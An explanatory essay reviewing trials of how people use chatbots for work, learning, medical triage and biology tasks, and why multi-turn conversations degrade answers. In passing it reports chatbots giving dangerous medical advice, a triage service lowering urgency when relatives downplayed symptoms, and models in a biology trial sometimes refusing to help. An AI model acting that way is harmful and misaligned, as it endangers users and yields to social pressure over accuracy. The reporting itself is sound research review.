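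*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos et al., 2025) shows in more detail where beginners get stuck. It reports an experiment on how well employees at IG Group, a British financial trading company, could do another department's work. Seventy-eight employees planned and wrote articles about investing for the company's website in 2024. Twelve were web analysts, who did this as part of their job, 26 were marketing specialists, and 40 were technology specialists such as programmers and data scientists. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use IG's own generative AI tools.

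Planning an article involved background research, choosing keywords and writing an outline. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives the average grades of people who had AI, out of 5:

| | Plan | Article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

AI also cut average planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and average writing time from 87 minutes to 22. So the technology specialists could quickly produce a good plan and then a weaker article.

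*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), co-written by Bojinov, one of the researchers, explains the weaker articles. Interviews showed that the technology specialists often made the AI's draft worse by editing it. They were used to technical documents, so they removed marketing language, cut articles below the length that works well with search engines, and deleted the lines inviting readers to take action. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing.

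These specialists misunderstood the article's purpose. IG wanted it to attract customers, but they made it short and direct, as a technical manual should be. The AI had supplied some of the marketing skill they lacked, and they took it out because they didn't recognise it.

The experiment was small, with only 12 web analysts, so finding no difference between them and the marketing specialists is weak evidence that the two groups performed equally well. The explanation about editing is also based on what people told interviewers. Grading the AI's unedited drafts alongside the finished articles would show how much the editing lowered their quality.

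### What people can do once the chatbot is gone

Wiles and colleagues finished the BCG trial with five technical questions that everyone had to answer without ChatGPT. One asked for the probability that a coin tossed three times lands on heads every time. The ChatGPT group did no better on these questions than the control group, even though it had just done much better on the tasks. Participants had practised for only a few hours, and the control group had practised too, so the result doesn't rule out that people learn from using a chatbot for months.

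Someone who needs only one program written may not need to learn anything, since they can use the chatbot again. But a consultant who completes a statistics task without learning any statistics is no better prepared to notice a mistake in the next one. The trial also left people overconfident in the tool. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group rated GPT-4's chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did on four problems it couldn't solve, including choosing the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe.

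Cruces and colleagues found a more encouraging result. Immediately after the task, they took the assistant away and asked participants to explain the root cause of the business problem and recall details from the case. Lower-education participants who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. The gain among higher-education participants was smaller and could have been due to chance.

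The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different kinds of knowledge. The BCG questions covered general knowledge of coding and statistics, while the questions in Argentina were about a case that participants had just spent time on. Someone can understand why one fictional company is in trouble without getting better at diagnosing other companies.

In Argentina, people who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they put much effort into the task. But in the follow-up, heavy users did substantially better only if they had also worked hard. A boss who saw only the replies couldn't have told which employees understood the problem.

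In both trials, people used AI to finish a task. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) studied its use for learning. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use textbooks, videos, other people and anything else except a language model. Everyone then took a 28-question multiple-choice exam and could use one page of notes.

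The ChatGPT group scored 56% on average and the other group 48%, but 9 people dropped out of the ChatGPT group and 20 out of the other. The 8-point difference understates the benefit of ChatGPT if the least motivated students left, since those who remained were unusually keen, but overstates it if able students left because they had better uses for their time. This result is much less secure than the one from BCG because the gap is modest and the dropout uneven.

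Anand and Idan found that skill with chatbots predicted which students gained most from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not. They define this skill as writing precise requests, checking the answers and refining them. Students who knew little about the subject gained more than others if they had this skill, and much less if they didn't.

This fits an expert's suggestion, in an interview with Paskov and colleagues, that some beginners mainly lack practice with the tool. However, it's unclear how Anand and Idan measured the skill. They list it among the things students rated themselves on, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to assess it. The skill also wasn't enough at IG, where technology specialists whom Candelon and Bojinov describe as highly capable with AI tools could get a good draft out of the AI but didn't know what made it good.

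### Who wrote the question

The researchers had already chosen the measure, the period and the number of customers, so the BCG consultants didn't have to decide what to find out from the customer data. The researchers also explained how to deal with missing, junk and duplicate entries, because they wanted to test the ability to write working code separately from knowledge of how to clean data.

Suppose a real client wants to know which customers' loss would hurt it most. A consultant might ask ChatGPT for a program that finds the five customers with the highest average cost per order, and get one that works perfectly. But those five could each have placed one large order and never come back, while the client's most valuable customers place small orders every week. The consultant would then be giving the client bad advice, even though the program would get full marks in the trial.

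The other trials also gave people a question, though some left more for them to work out:

| Trial | What participants received | What they had to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BCG, coding | Two data files, rules for cleaning them and an exact question | How to write the program |
| BCG, prediction | Match results and a request to measure predictability | What to measure and how |
| IG Group | An article to plan and write | What would appeal to readers |
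| Cruces and colleagues | An email from a boss and the relevant information | What was causing the problem and how to fix it |
| Anand and Idan | A subject to study | Which topics to ask about, and in what order |

The task in Cruces and colleagues' study comes closest to realistic research, because participants had to find a cause. But the boss had already noticed a problem, asked for a diagnosis and supplied the evidence. The shop owner who blamed online sellers went wrong earlier, by never asking the chatbot to look for a cause.

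These trials are therefore good evidence that chatbots help people with clearly defined tasks, which are common in ordinary life. An employee may get a precise request from a manager, or a student from a teacher. An amateur has even used a chatbot to solve an open mathematics problem that mathematicians had already stated precisely. The trials are much weaker evidence that chatbots help people who have to come up with the question themselves.

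This limitation matters more with newer models. The newest model named in any of these trials is GPT-4.1, from April 2025. A chatbot of December 2026 could probably do BCG's coding task without help, so a repeat of the trial would presumably find a larger gain. The person would then mostly be deciding what to ask for and whether the answer is useful, which the task was designed to leave out.

A trial at Bocconi University in Milan offers some evidence on whether people can learn to think harder about a problem while using a chatbot. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance. The trial ran from 29 to 31 October 2025, according to its registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Each student had ChatGPT with GPT-4o (a 2024 model), a short training in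 causal reasoning, both, or neither. The training was a game that taught students to explain why an action should have an effect and when it wouldn't.

The students then had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words of advice for the university's merchandise shop. They had to suggest how to make more former students aware of the shop and get more of them to use it. Three master's students graded each answer from 1 to 5 on these two goals.

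ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.86 points, from a baseline of 2.09. It also brought the advice closer to the recommendations of three experts, including the shop's manager. About half of the improvement remained after the researchers accounted for the number of ideas, the coherence of the argument and other features of the text. This suggests ChatGPT improved the advice itself as well as the writing.

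The training in causal reasoning didn't raise grades, and may have lowered them slightly. But students who had it explained the reasons behind their suggestions more often (by about 0.55 standard deviations), described what would make a suggestion fail more often (by about 0.85), and had more varied ideas. ChatGPT alone raised grades but had little or no effect on these other measures. Students who had both kept the benefits of the training and got the higher grades that came with ChatGPT.

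This is somewhat encouraging. Students kept asking why a plan should work when they could have left the thinking to ChatGPT, and that question is a good way to discover that a plan addresses the wrong problem. It might have helped the shop owner, who would have had to explain how a loyalty card could bring back customers who came for candles.

But the Bocconi students could not change the question, because the researchers had already decided that the shop's problem was awareness and use among former students. A student who concluded that the shop should concentrate on tourists would have scored badly, even if this was the best advice. Asirvatham and colleagues found that answers that explained causes or described possible failures tended to get lower grades, and that graders marked down unusual solutions. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the trial, *Better answers, broader thinking*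 (2026), that the grading could miss an idea that no other student had.

Readers graded the advice, but their grades don't show how it would affect the shop's sales. The unusual ideas may or may not have been better than the standard ones. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each treatment and had only 13 classes, so a few unusually strong or tired classes could have shifted the results. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, although the findings about causal reasoning would do little to promote ChatGPT.

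Anand and Idan tested a more direct way of helping people who don't know what to ask. They gave some beginners in their ChatGPT group a roadmap that listed the essential topics and suggested an order for studying them. These students scored 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for beginners with ChatGPT but no roadmap. Their scores were also less spread out, and the roadmap seemed to most help students who were bad at using chatbots. An extra hour of study each day made no difference.

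The evidence for the roadmap is only suggestive, because a difference this size could fairly easily arise by chance. If the effect is real, one page written by someone who knows the subject helped beginners more than three extra hours with ChatGPT. ChatGPT could have written a similar page on request, but a beginner may not think to ask for one.

When people bring their own problems, the results are less consistent. Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment by Otis and colleagues, who gave entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI assistant for business advice. On average, the assistant made no significant difference to their revenues or profits. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained, while those whose businesses were doing badly lost. In the Argentine experiment with the imaginary boss, by contrast, the weaker group gained most.

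We can't tell from profits alone whether the struggling entrepreneurs asked the wrong questions. They may have asked sensible questions and lacked the money or skill to follow the advice. Experienced people also don't always benefit more when workers are free to choose their own work. Cruces and colleagues cite data on more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers got most of the benefit, but also three field experiments, with 4,867 developers, in which the less experienced gained more.

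A chatbot can sometimes help people work out what to ask. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) studied researchers working outside their main field, who found AI most helpful where they knew least. Eighty percent were highly confident in their main field, compared with 27% in their second. One used Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes a report, to get started in language processing. The tool found little that was new to this researcher in their established field, but in the unfamiliar one it turned up concepts they hadn't known existed and could then search for.

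These are the researchers' own impressions, and people who know little about a field have trouble judging what a chatbot tells them about it. The researchers were new to the subject, but they also had an advantage over most non-technical users because they had years of practice at research, including following up unfamiliar terms and checking the quality of sources.

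## Why a person with a chatbot often does worse than the chatbot alone

GPT-4 couldn't finish the BCG tasks by itself, but a chatbot has enough information to answer many other questions. In some trials, it scored higher alone than with a user. The exchange can fail at four points. The user may leave out something important, the chatbot may give a poor reply, the user may draw the wrong conclusion from the reply, or the user may be unable to act on good advice.

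Small losses at each point add up. If users have an 80% chance of getting past each of the four points, only about 41% get a useful result (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This is only a rough guide, because real users can sometimes recover from a failure, for example when they already know part of the answer.

### The Oxford medical trial

In a 2026 poll, 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots help with this decision.

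The researchers worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother feels constantly out of breath and exhausted. The scenarios gave symptoms, medical history and details of the person's life. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, had to say what they thought was wrong and what to do about it, such as treating it at home, seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had already settled the right course of action.

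The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (all 2024 models), or to use any source they liked, which for most people meant a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
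| People with any other source | over 40% | no worse than with a chatbot |

Bean and colleagues summarize their results by saying that chatbot users did no better than the control group, but chatbot users did worse at naming the condition. Adam Mahdi, who led the research, told Science News that the control group's lead on conditions was statistically meaningful (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

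The course of action matters more to a patient than the diagnosis, though the fall in diagnostic accuracy from 94.9% to 34.5% gets most of the attention. Someone who mistakes bleeding on the brain for meningitis and calls an ambulance has still made the right decision. The chatbots alone were not very good at choosing what to do. Healthcare Digital's *Oxford University* gives their scores as 64.7% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for Command R+ and 48.8% for Llama 3. Even users who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would, on average, have chosen wrongly more than four times in ten. Adding a person lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points on the diagnosis but only about 12 on the decision.

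### What went wrong in the conversations

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, according to Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026). Users often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbots sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information too. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, attributes about half of the mistakes to users. That estimate is rough if it comes from the same 30 conversations.

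One participant who was given a gallstones scenario told the chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour. The chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant hadn't mentioned where the pain was or how often it came, and these details would probably have pointed to gallstones.

Two other participants using GPT-4o had the same scenario, about bleeding on the brain. One described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache, and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other reported the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room.

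The first participant left out the word "suddenly", but the chatbot's poor reply was also partly to blame. A bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis, which GPT-4o's reply to the other participant included as a possibility. The first participant's description was enough to warrant concern, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

Participants often didn't know which details a chatbot needed (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). Mahdi says people tend to give information a little at a time, and partial or irrelevant details easily distract chatbots. For example, a trip to Saudi Arabia could change the answer dramatically.

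*Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that the chatbot often mentioned the correct diagnosis at some point in the conversation, but the user no longer considered it a real possibility by the end. The chatbots' replies made it difficult to hold on to the right condition. According to the health technology site DHInsights, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which only 34% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33.

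The chatbots made about 0.75 correct suggestions per conversation (2.21 × 0.34), so at most about 75% of conversations contained one. Given the full scenario, the models had named a correct condition 94.9% of the time. By this rough calculation, at least 20 percentage points were lost because the chatbot didn't name a correct condition in the conversation, and up to another 40 were lost when it did but the user didn't choose it.

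It was reasonable for users to drop suggestions, because about two in three were wrong and a patient who can't tell which still has to choose. Participants could name more than one condition, so they would probably have scored better by listing everything the chatbot mentioned. But a list containing both indigestion and gallstones would do little to help someone decide whether to go to hospital.

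### Written problems in biology

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for chatbots. The study gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve on paper or by computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without chatbots. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program, and most did a single task. The chatbots were mainly models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People working without chatbots could search the web, with AI summaries turned off.

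Access to chatbots raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with chatbots beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Yet the novices often did worse than the chatbots did alone:

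| Test | Novices with chatbots | Chatbots alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills | 42% | 61% |
| Molecular biology | 25% | 49% |
| Human pathogens | 41% | 41% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions | 28% | 11% on average, 21% for the best |

The figures for chatbots alone are larger partly because Zhang and colleagues compare novices with the best-performing model on most tests, while a novice had to work out which of several chatbots to believe. The novices' win on Humanity's Last Exam is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a few participants found its questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

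In the Oxford trial, many users failed to give the chatbot the facts. Here the novices could have given it the whole written question word for word, so missing information is a weaker explanation. More of the loss probably came from how they used the answers.

Chatbots made no detectable difference on one long task. Participants with them scored 53%, and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left the chatbots little to find. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

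### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In practical work, a person can also fail by having the right instructions but being unable to follow them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and had to complete several tasks without human guidance.

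Half the participants could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of chatbot training before the trial began. Expectations were high because, as METR notes, o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This doesn't rule out an effect from chatbots. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with chatbots and 19% without. With so few successes, a trial this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

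Other results suggest a modest benefit. On one task, 69% of people with chatbots succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the chatbot group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis came after the main result. Even the top of the range is well below what one might expect from scores on written tests.

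A chatbot can't do laboratory work by itself, so there is no score for the chatbot alone. But the records show several places where its knowledge didn't lead to results. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for some tasks and often got important details wrong in another. People with chatbots requested their first materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Measuring only speed would have made them look more productive.

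Four in ten people with chatbots never uploaded a picture, so the chatbots couldn't see what was happening on their workbenches. Neither uploading more pictures nor using the chatbots more predicted success on the one task where the researchers could check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues think some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. During the trial, people with chatbots lost some confidence in them, while people without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

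The three trials lost value in different places:

| | Bean and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **What the user told the chatbot** | Often left out symptoms | Could pass on the full question | Often didn't show it their work |
| **What the chatbot replied** | A mix of right and wrong conditions, and often the wrong course of action | Many wrong answers, even from the best models | Good instructions for some tasks, wrong details for another |
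| **What the user took from it** | Often dropped the correct condition | Often ended up with a worse answer than the chatbot's | Ordered the right materials no more often than people without chatbots |
| **What the user then did** | Chose a course of action on paper | Submitted an answer | Struggled to carry out the work |

Better models would help most when the problem is the chatbot's reply. They would help less when the user hasn't mentioned a symptom, and even less when the user knows what to do but lacks the skill to do it.

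### Trusting a chatbot too little

A person can do worse than a chatbot alone by giving its answer less weight than its accuracy deserves, which researchers call under-reliance. The Oxford participants who dropped a correct diagnosis made this mistake, at least in hindsight. Most warnings about chatbots concern the opposite mistake, believing them too readily.

It may also explain part of the loss in the written biology trial. About 83% of the novices with chatbots tried to verify the chatbots' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the chatbots tended to do better.

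Deferring to the chatbot makes sense on questions that novices can hardly answer at all. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gets 49% of the questions right and a novice gets 5%. If the novice overrules the chatbot on half the questions, chosen at random, the score drops to 27%. Overruling it helps only when the novice can tell which of its answers are wrong, which usually takes knowledge the novice lacks. However, the trial didn't randomly assign people to defer more or less, and those who deferred more may also have written better requests.

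GPT-4o told one Oxford participant to rest in a dark room, and doing so would have been dangerous. Telling people to trust chatbots more, or less, is therefore poor advice unless they also know how reliable the chatbot is on the question at hand. In the written biology trial, participants could have learned this only from the models' scores on similar questions, but the researchers withheld the correct answers.

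Surveys suggest that many people are cautious about chatbots' advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people who looked for health information online, 63 of whom had used chatbots. About 48% of the chatbot users followed the advice they got and only 19% cross-checked it, both lower rates than for search engines or health websites. Some may have ignored the advice without finding out whether it was right. The sample is small, and chatbots have become more common since the survey.

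Researchers know least about what people actually do after asking a chatbot. For symptom assessment, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of whether people follow the advice relied largely on what they said they intended to do. One exception is a study by Cotte and colleagues, which tracked patients' actual care as well as their intentions after they used an AI symptom-assessment tool. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) reports that patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. However, these patients used a platform built for assessing symptoms, not a general chatbot.

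### Made-up patients

Ethan Goh, a doctor who leads an AI research network at Stanford, told the New York Times that people may use chatbots differently when they ask about their own health instead of a made-up scenario. Real patients might therefore do better or worse than the participants in the Oxford study. They know where it hurts without rereading a page, and they have a stronger reason to keep asking until the answer makes sense. But the participants had every important fact in front of them, while a real patient may never think to mention a new medicine or a long flight.

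*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on real illness. From June 2025 to April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit users described their symptoms to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The researchers, who work for Google, randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The other four versions asked questions to get more information, and some of them used the standard questions doctors learn for taking a medical history.

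For people who later reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other clinician, a chatbot counted as accurate if its top five suggestions included that diagnosis. The two versions that asked standard questions were accurate 78% of the time, and the two that chose their own questions 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, these four versions were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead.

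This is good evidence that chatbots do much worse when they wait for users to volunteer information, and that asking questions can recover some of the loss. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses, not the user's conclusion. The Oxford participants often had the right condition on their screens too, and a user given five possibilities could have the same problem choosing between them.

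Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot, but they couldn't ask questions of their own. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) let resident physicians and a range of AI models question the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 exchanges per case. The physicians diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly, while the models averaged 27%. The physicians asked questions that distinguished between likely causes, and the models tended to ask generic ones. So a chatbot that interviews the user can improve on an ordinary chatbot and still be much less accurate than a doctor.

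Using a program as the patient is a weakness. Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with simulated ones, which did much better than the real participants and didn't predict how the chatbots would fail with real people.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

GPT-4o was among the best chatbots when the Oxford trial took place in late 2024, but it was old by the time *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current models answer health questions much better and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The chatbots alone already named 94.9% of the conditions in the trial, so more medical knowledge couldn't have improved that score much, but it could have improved their advice about what to do. Asking better questions could have helped with both.

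*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models begin a conversation. In July 2026, four scripted patients each sent a short, vague first message to the models closest to those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

One script began with a patient who was throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. All three models replied with home care advice and a list of warning signs, but no questions about long-term illness or regular medicines. Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. When the patient instead opened with chest pain, all three replies began with emergency warnings and questions. The replies were more cautious when the first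 message sounded more alarming, so a patient who wrongly thought the problem was minor got less cautious advice.

In 8 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply contained at least three questions about how urgent the problem was. But these often came in the same message as the advice, and a sick person might read a few lines about bland food and close the chat. *CARE-Bench* describes the same problem, in which replies combine self-care advice, emergency warnings and questions, and leave the user to work out what to do next. The Oxford participants had struggled to work this out in 2024.

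Hua and colleagues then added an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice. None of the 12 conversations began with home care after that, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply. The instruction was more reliable at getting the models to ask questions first than at improving the questions. The test used only four scripts and ran each one once per model, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

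People may be willing to answer such questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary chatbot with one that asked for context, and preferred the second, even though it could take several more exchanges to answer. The study didn't test whether they reached better decisions. The airport clerks' passengers were less patient, but they were in a hurry and sure of what they wanted.

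Newer systems may still have trouble recommending the right course of action. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by doctors. The service recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to change its recommendation, usually to something less urgent, when family or friends had played down the symptoms.

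Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that this test made the chatbot choose from four options and stopped it from asking questions. They tested five other recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in this format and with messages like those a patient would write. They attribute the failures to the format. If they are right, a chatbot's score when tested alone can be too low as well as too high, depending on how researchers pose the questions.

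Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether the gap between chatbots and their users has narrowed. Newer models ask more questions, and Breda and colleagues' results suggest this should help. But a better model can widen the gap if its score rises faster than its users' scores. A registered trial listed by Syfrah may partly answer this. It randomly assigns laypeople to use either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose common illnesses and decide what care they need, and compares their decisions with those of doctors and of DeepSeek alone.

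## How long conversations go off course

People often give a chatbot the facts of a problem a few at a time, as participants in the Oxford trial did with their symptoms. They read the reply and then add something they left out. People do this with each other too, but chatbots often handle late information badly.

A chatbot normally rereads the whole conversation before each reply, as *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) explains. Some products summarise the older parts once a conversation gets very long. The conversation includes the chatbot's own replies, so if it guessed at a missing detail in its first reply, the guess is still there at the fourth, next to the facts the user supplied. GPT-4o picked up wrong items from users' survival lists, and a chatbot can pick up its own mistakes in the same way.

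*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) uses a school arithmetic problem as an example. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt each hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours.

Suppose the user mentions the melting last. By then the chatbot has been told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and it may already have answered 3 hours. It should discard that answer and work from the facts again, but it might try to adjust the answer instead. For example, it could calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. This sounds sensible, but snowballs also melt during the extra 1.2 hours, so Jay would have only about 50. The user has just seen the chatbot take the melting into account,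 and has little reason to suspect that the new answer still relies on the old 3 hours.

### The same request, whole or in pieces

To measure the damage, Laban and Hayashi took 600 complete requests from existing tests and split each into pieces. The first piece gave the overall aim, and each of the others added one fact or condition. A second model, usually GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models this way, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025), and ran every request ten times. Including the comparison conditions, they simulated more than 200,000 conversations.

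One comparison gave the model the original request in a single message. Another gave it all the pieces in a single message, as a list, to check whether the rewording had caused problems. It had caused few, since scores on the list averaged 95% of those on the original. When the same pieces arrived one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39%. These are GPT-4.1's scores, out of 100:

| Task | Whole request | One piece at a time |
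| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 72.6 |
| Writing a database query | 93.0 | 46.0 |
| Giving commands to other software | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table in a sentence | 54.6 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising about 20 documents | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The strongest models lost about the same share of their scores as the weaker ones. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

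A model can give different answers to the same request, so Laban and Hayashi used the repeated runs to distinguish a drop in aptitude from a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a request, roughly how well it does on a good run. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, roughly the gap between a good run and a bad one. A model that scores 95 on a good run and 80 on a bad one has an aptitude of 95 and an unreliability of 15.

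Splitting the requests reduced aptitude by 16% on average and increased unreliability by 112%. The model in the example would score about 80 on a good run and 48 on a bad one. In the experiment, the gap between good and bad runs averaged about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended much more on luck. A user normally sees only one run and can't tell whether it was a good one.

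Answering too soon seems to be part of the problem. On the coding and mathematics tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The researchers didn't control when a model answered, so some of this difference may come from the problems. But the answers looked like repairs of earlier attempts. They grew longer with each try, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a single message.

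Models also made less use of information from the middle of a conversation. In the summarising task, the simulated user supplied new documents with each message. After eight messages, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last message, compared with 8% to documents from the second and third.

Even a short conversation can go off course. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into two pieces made them about as unreliable as splitting it into eight. But neither model got noticeably worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. Each sentence could mostly be translated without the others, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer to the snowball problem. Someone who asks a chatbot twenty separate questions is therefore at less risk than someone who adds a new fact to the same question twenty times. Finding out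 why a shop's sales fell is more like adding facts to one question.

### Newer models

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Python coding improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, published results for five models on the same kinds of task:

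| Model | Points lost, out of 100, when requests came in pieces |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

These losses are in points, so they can't be compared directly with the 39% and 33%, which are shares of the original score. But the same table includes GPT-4o, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which is about two years newer, lost about 30% less. That is a real improvement, though most of the loss remains. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on whole requests but not the smallest loss, so a model's results on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how well it handles late information.

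### Removing the chatbot's own replies

To test whether earlier replies cause the trouble, Li and colleagues took 2,973 of the finished conversations, kept all the user's messages, and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This small average conceals large changes in both directions. Four of the tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong, and for these the researchers counted how many results changed:

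| Result of the original conversation | Conversations | Result after replacing the replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 595 | 303 became right (51%) |
| Right | 1,329 | 195 became wrong (15%) |

Replacing the replies corrected half of the wrong answers but also made some right answers wrong, and there were more than twice as many right answers to begin with. The net gain was 108 right answers out of 1,924. Replacing earlier replies removes the useful work in them along with the mistakes. Scores rose by 0.223 on commands to other software but fell by 0.133 on coding, perhaps because the model no longer had access to its own half-finished program.

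Li and colleagues then selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when given the whole request. They replaced each reply before the last, one at a time, with the neutral text and let the model rewrite everything that followed. In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the final score.

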